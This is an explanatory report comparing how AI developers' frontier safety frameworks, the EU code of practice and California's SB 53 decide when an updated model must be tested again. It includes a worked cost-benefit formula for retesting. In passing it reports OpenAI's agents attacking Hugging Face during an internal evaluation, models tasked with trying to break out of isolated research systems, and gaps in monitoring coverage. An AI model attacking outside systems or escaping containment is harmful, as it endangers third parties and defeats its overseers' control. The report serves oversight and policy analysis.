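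The comparison with every earlier model leaves a gap. Suppose Anthropic retrains a mid-sized Claude model, and it becomes much better at biology but remains weaker than the largest Claude model. Test results for the old version no longer describe the new one, yet the first condition doesn't apply. Evaluation of the updated model would wait until the next Risk Report, up to six months away.

That may be sensible when the concern is risk to the public, since a more capable model is already available, but it doesn't much help someone who needs to know whether a result for the mid-sized model still holds. The first condition also concerns only capability, so a public model that became more deceptive without becoming more capable would not meet it.

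An obligation to publish an analysis is also weaker than an obligation to test. A Risk Report must include evaluation results for each model it covers, but Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together and to justify grouping them. Readers should therefore check whether a result comes from the deployed version or from one that Anthropic considers similar.

Under a separate rule for safeguards, Anthropic must keep its practices in line with what a Risk Report describes, or track and report noteworthy deviations. It should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. Someone relying on a test of Anthropic's filters may therefore learn of an important change only in the next report.

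### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI has no fixed interval. Its framework of April 2025 applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report doesn't address. (A Safeguards Report describes the protections for a deployment and how well they work.) The examples include:

- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release;
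- agents, including important internal ones, that substantially advance the frontier of capability;
- significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding major features, if the old reports no longer reasonably apply;
- incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) with unexpectedly large gains in capability.

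The third example is closest to the idea of a configuration used here, because it can require a new assessment even when the weights haven't changed. The fourth is hard to apply in practice, because OpenAI can't know that an update has brought an unexpectedly large gain without measuring it. METR found the same flaw in its own definition of incremental development.

OpenAI frequently runs automated tests that take few resources and reserves more intensive ones for cases that need them. Every deployment covered by its framework goes through the automated tests. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, then decides whether a model has crossed a threshold or needs closer study. The group also decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear.

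According to a footnote, when OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes a model that was below the "High" threshold, the new version ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly. This presumption does not extend to new versions of models that had already reached High.

New elicitation techniques can also be a reason to test again, because they can make an old capability result out of date even if the model's weights stay the same. OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get from the model, so it monitors new techniques and reassesses its evaluations "as needed", but without a set deadline.

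### OpenAI's changes since August 2026

The 2025 version of the framework did not yet contain full safeguards for a model at the "Critical" level, and OpenAI had expected to update it before any of its models reached that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that GPT-6 Astra might have reached Critical in cybersecurity, and began requiring monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools. After more evaluations, it announced on 1 September that Astra met the threshold.

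In this case, the controls were tightened on suspicion, before the fuller tests were run. Tightening them first is safer than waiting for a conclusive result, especially when the tests involve running a dangerous model.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI promised to extend the framework to cover safeguards across both training and deployment. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal to public use. Teams of its strongest models also continuously try to break out of the isolated research systems.

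These reviews add two points before public release at which OpenAI must look at the evidence again. They don't cover changes OpenAI makes to a model that has already reached the last stage, so what should happen then still depends on the framework's triggers.

### Google DeepMind's two conditions

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, requires a full capability assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model, except in low-risk cases such as deployment to a small group of trusted testers. A later version needs another full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and Google DeepMind believes that the gain could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

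To check the first condition after each completed post-training run, Google DeepMind compares various checkpoints with the last one that was fully assessed. It considers general benchmark scores and characteristics such as the model's size and origin. It may also run light versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities.

Comparing each new version with the last fully assessed checkpoint shows when small updates have added up to a material change. Suppose a company considers a gain of 5 points material, and each update adds 3. If it compared each version only with the one before, it would never see a material gain. After two updates, though, the model is 6 points above the assessed checkpoint.

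Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds below the dangerous levels to warn it when a model could reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or change the thresholds. It may also raise a threshold that a model has reached if it judges that the model is still far from the dangerous level and the risk remains acceptable.

Raising a threshold can be right, since the first one may have been too cautious. But outsiders can't tell a justified increase from a convenient one unless the company publishes its evidence. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review on the blog Frontier Risk, calls that version an improvement overall but criticises its reliance on internal judgment and limited accountability to outsiders. The same criticism applies to much of OpenAI's framework, in which a group of the company's leaders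 settles unclear cases.

The table compares the three policies.

| Possible trigger | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No set amount | No set amount | No set amount, but model size counts in the light check |
| Elapsed time | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | No set interval | No set interval |
| New tools or scaffolds | Not listed separately | Major new features, and agents that substantially advance the frontier | Not listed separately, but the first assessment should allow for likely scaffolds |
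| Changes in deployment | Public release of a significantly more capable model, and some internal models | Any significant change that makes the old reports inapplicable | First external deployment, and later versions that meet both conditions |
| Incidents | Not a trigger for a separate analysis | Evidence that safeguards are failing leads to a review of them | Monitoring after release feeds into further analysis |

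### Light and full assessments under the EU code

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) distinguishes light tests from a full risk assessment. Light tests can be automated and don't have to meet the code's full standards for evaluations. Developers run them at trigger points that they choose and must justify in their safety frameworks. A trigger point can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development, who has access to the model, inference compute or affordances (what the model can access and act on).

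Under the code, a developer must do a full risk assessment before it places a model on the market, and again when it has grounds to update its Model Report, the document in which it explains the model's risks to the EU's AI Office. In a full assessment, the developer identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. It needn't repeat any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate, but it has to be able to defend its judgment that the old results still apply.

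Whether a new release needs a full assessment can depend on whether it counts as a new model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) quotes the European Commission's guidelines, under which everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run is part of one model's lifecycle. Two numbered releases from one pre-training run may therefore be a single model under EU law. The duty to assess a model before placing it on the market may then apply only to the first release, and the second would need a full assessment only if the changes were material.

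Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, OpenAI updates a Model Report after a serious incident, when further post-training materially changes the model's capabilities, or when new uses or integrations materially increase the risk. This framework covers smaller harms than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident.

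OpenAI commits only vaguely to light tests, saying it "may from time to time" run them at trigger points. These may include the release of an updated model or a reason to believe that a model's risk has changed. The code requires developers to run light tests at the trigger points they have chosen, so this wording is weaker than the duty it is meant to implement.

METR's draft shows how specific a company could be about when to test again. Its hypothetical developer runs light tests at each doubling of effective compute, after each phase of post-training and before giving a model new tools. It also tests before more teams get access and before the model takes on significant internal work. If effective compute rises eightfold, the doubling rule alone requires three tests, whereas a fourfold rule would require one. METR wrote the draft to illustrate the legal requirements and does not recommend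 it as sufficient for safety.

### Models that count as similarly safe

At least every six months, METR's hypothetical developer repeats the full assessment of its most capable models on the market. It can skip this for a model if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

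OpenAI has a similar list of exceptions, but its first one requires only that the model's capabilities haven't materially changed. If OpenAI gave a model access to customers' email, the model's affordances would change even if its capabilities did not. OpenAI's six-monthly check could then end without an update, whereas a developer following METR's list could not use the first exception. A change in how often the model deceives people would have the same effect.

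To use the "similarly safe or safer" exception, a developer compares the new model with one whose risks it has already assessed and found acceptable. The new model must score at most negligibly higher on suitable lightweight benchmarks. The developer must also foresee no materially different ways for the new model to cause serious harm, and know of no difference in design, behavior, tools or safeguards likely to increase the risk. The exception can also remove the need for some outside testing. The developer METR describes gives outside evaluators access to its most capable versions unless the model is similarly safe or safer.

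This exception for updates that add little risk makes the code much more workable. Without it, evaluators would spend much of their time confirming that nothing had changed. Under the code, 20 business days is appropriate for most outside evaluations, so testing each of GPT-4o's five major updates in its first year would have taken 20 weeks.

The exception's main weakness is its reliance on light benchmarks. In experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, models with nearly equal scores behaved very differently under other conditions, so equal benchmark scores are much better evidence of similar capability than of similar behavior. Requiring the developer to know of no relevant differences doesn't solve this, because a developer that hasn't looked for differences won't know of any. The exception is easiest to defend when the model is clearly weaker than its reference model, or when the developer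 has also compared the two on the behavior in question.

### When someone else modifies the model

The EU guidelines also cover companies that modify another developer's model. As a rough criterion, a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find out the original's training compute, and the original counts as a model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

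A company would have to use more than 10²⁵ operations to meet the compute criterion when modifying a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Hardly any fine-tuning comes close, and the run that removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals was tiny by comparison. Small companies therefore avoid a heavy legal duty, but the criterion is almost useless for identifying which modified models need new safety tests.

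The original developer's duties don't fully cover models that customers fine-tune, because the lifecycle METR quotes includes only development by the provider or on its behalf. OpenAI's framework counts enabling fine-tuning as a change that can require a new assessment, so OpenAI should consider in advance what customers might do. That still leaves nobody required to test each customer's copy for severe risks, so a company that fine-tunes a model should assume that no one else will test the result.

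California's SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The developer's safety framework must explain how it decides what counts as substantial. OpenAI's safety framework for SB 53 is its Frontier Governance Framework, which doesn't define a substantial modification. In it, OpenAI commits to updating a Model Report when the old justification no longer holds, but only for models subject to the EU's AI Act.

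### Four changes to one deployed model

Suppose a developer has fully assessed a model, found it just below OpenAI's High threshold and released it in the EU. It then considers four changes: a new system prompt, a tool that lets the model run code on remote computers, further reinforcement learning, and a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit weights. The table shows which changes would require a new test or analysis under each policy.

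| Change | Anthropic | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Google DeepMind | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | No | No, unless the old reports cease to apply | No | Unclear |
| New tool | Unclear | Yes, if the old reports cease to apply | Unclear | Full assessment if the risk rises materially |
| Further reinforcement learning | Only if the model becomes significantly more capable than all those analysed | Yes, if it could plausibly reach High | Light check, then a full assessment if both conditions hold | Full assessment if capabilities change materially |
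| 8-bit weights | No | Ordinarily no | Probably no | Unclear |

A "no" in Anthropic's column means the change doesn't require a separate analysis. The model would still appear in the next Risk Report if it was in public use on the coverage date.

The system prompt is the easiest thing to change and the least likely to require a new test, because the companies' triggers mostly concern new capabilities and a prompt rarely adds any. METR's draft goes further and requires a full assessment after a material change to a model's propensities or configurations, both of which a prompt can change. But the change has to be material to a large-scale risk. A prompt that made a chatbot insult its users would not qualify, while one that told an agent with access to a power grid to act without asking permission might.

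OpenAI's framework gives the clearest guidance on the new tool because it lists significant new features, though the old report may still apply if OpenAI tested the model with a similar tool. Google DeepMind tries to cover new tools in advance by testing with the scaffolds that people are likely to use, but its triggers for later versions concern the model itself and don't address a new tool for the same version. Anthropic's trigger applies when it publicly deploys a more capable model, and it isn't clear whether adding a tool to an already deployed model counts.

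Reinforcement learning changes the weights, and all four policies can require some action. Google DeepMind's first step is the firmest, because it compares capabilities after every completed post-training run. Under OpenAI's framework, the model's position just below the High threshold matters most, since even a modest improvement could plausibly take it over. If the model were far below High, the same training might require no new assessment.

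Lower precision is unlikely to make the model more capable, so capability triggers mostly don't apply. OpenAI's footnote on quantized models is consistent with this, since the original model was below High. Relying on earlier capability results is therefore reasonable, but quantization can also weaken the safety behavior that an earlier test measured, as Hong and colleagues found at 3 bits. A developer could quantize its model to 3 bits and make the product worse in ways customers care about without any company's policy clearly requiring a new test.

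None of these triggers would reliably catch an accidental change. Anthropic's serving bugs in 2025 altered the answers people received, but nobody had decided to change the configuration, so nobody had occasion to ask beforehand whether the change needed a test. In such cases, only monitoring can prompt a new evaluation.

### Final model, safety margin or regular interval

The rules leave developers a lot of freedom, and people disagree about how developers should use it. Some, including the former OpenAI employee quoted by the Financial Times, think developers should test the exact model they release. This would have avoided the confusion over o1. Outsiders can also easily check it if the developer publishes the checkpoint's identifier.

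None of the three companies' policies clearly requires developers to test the exact version they release, every time they release one. OpenAI's comes closest, because its capability tests are meant to estimate what an attacker could get from the model it intends to deploy. Google DeepMind applies its risk management to various checkpoints before and after deployment. A strict rule requiring tests of the released version would not cover later updates unless the developer applied it to each one, and frequent updates would then leave little time for slow tests such as laboratory studies.

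The alternative is to test an earlier model and keep a large enough safety margin. Anthropic's sixfold buffer was one such margin, and Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are another. This lets evaluators start early and covers versions that don't yet exist. But the developer must be able to say how large the margin is, and Anthropic found that it couldn't do so with confidence. A margin also protects much less against changes in behavior, because behavior can get worse in a single update. Developers could reasonably use margins for capabilities and test the released version for the propensities that matter most.

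Both approaches focus on public release, but a model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that more capable models make internal development and testing riskier. It also disclosed that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, so not every training run or other use of models with tools was covered.

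This is the best argument for assessing the developer at regular intervals, including the models it uses only internally. Anthropic does roughly this in its Risk Reports, where it also reviews whether its decisions to use certain models internally between reports still appear reasonable. However, a later review can't prevent harm from a model that employees have already used for three months, so Anthropic's 30-day rule for unusually risky internal models is an important addition.

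The independence of regular assessments also depends on who carries them out. Anthropic requires a full external review only when a report covers models above its threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the report's conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request a review at other times. About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions about risk were right.

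The main objection to fixed intervals is that risk doesn't change on a schedule. A model may stay the same for six months and then change three times in a week, so evaluators may waste effort on models that haven't changed. An interval that is too short can also produce worse evidence. In 2024, for example, a deadline pushed Anthropic towards finishing its tests before the elicitation was good enough.

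People can get more capability from unchanged weights as scaffolds improve and compute budgets grow, and no update marks the moment when that capability becomes dangerous. Evaluating at regular intervals handles this kind of change better than waiting for a triggering event. The length of the interval should depend on the safety margin. By the rule given earlier, a six-month check on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would come in time if time horizons doubled every four months, but more than three weeks late if they doubled every 89 days.

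A developer therefore needs both event triggers and regular intervals for evaluating again. The guidelines quoted in METR's draft similarly suggest ongoing measures, with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions.

### A retesting rule for users

A company that uses someone else's model has to set its own triggers for the failures it cares about. It can compare the cost of a test with the loss the test might prevent. Let p be the chance that changes since the last test have pushed the system past the acceptable limit, q the chance that a new test would reveal this, L the loss that the company could then avoid, and C the cost of testing, including delay. A new test is worthwhile when

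p × q × L > C.

Suppose a test costs $30,000, would detect a problem 80% of the time and could prevent a loss of $5 million. The company should test when the chance that the problem is present is above 30,000/(0.8 × 5,000,000), or 0.75%. A minor update with a 0.5% chance of causing the problem doesn't justify a test on its own. After two such updates, the chance is 1 − 0.995², or about 1%, so testing is worthwhile.

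The company will usually have to guess p, and published comparisons between versions offer only rough guidance. The formula is still useful for ranking changes. A new tool with access to payments raises L, and an update to the weights raises p for almost every behavior. Unannounced updates raise p without the company's knowledge, so it should also set a date by which it will test again even if it hears of no changes.
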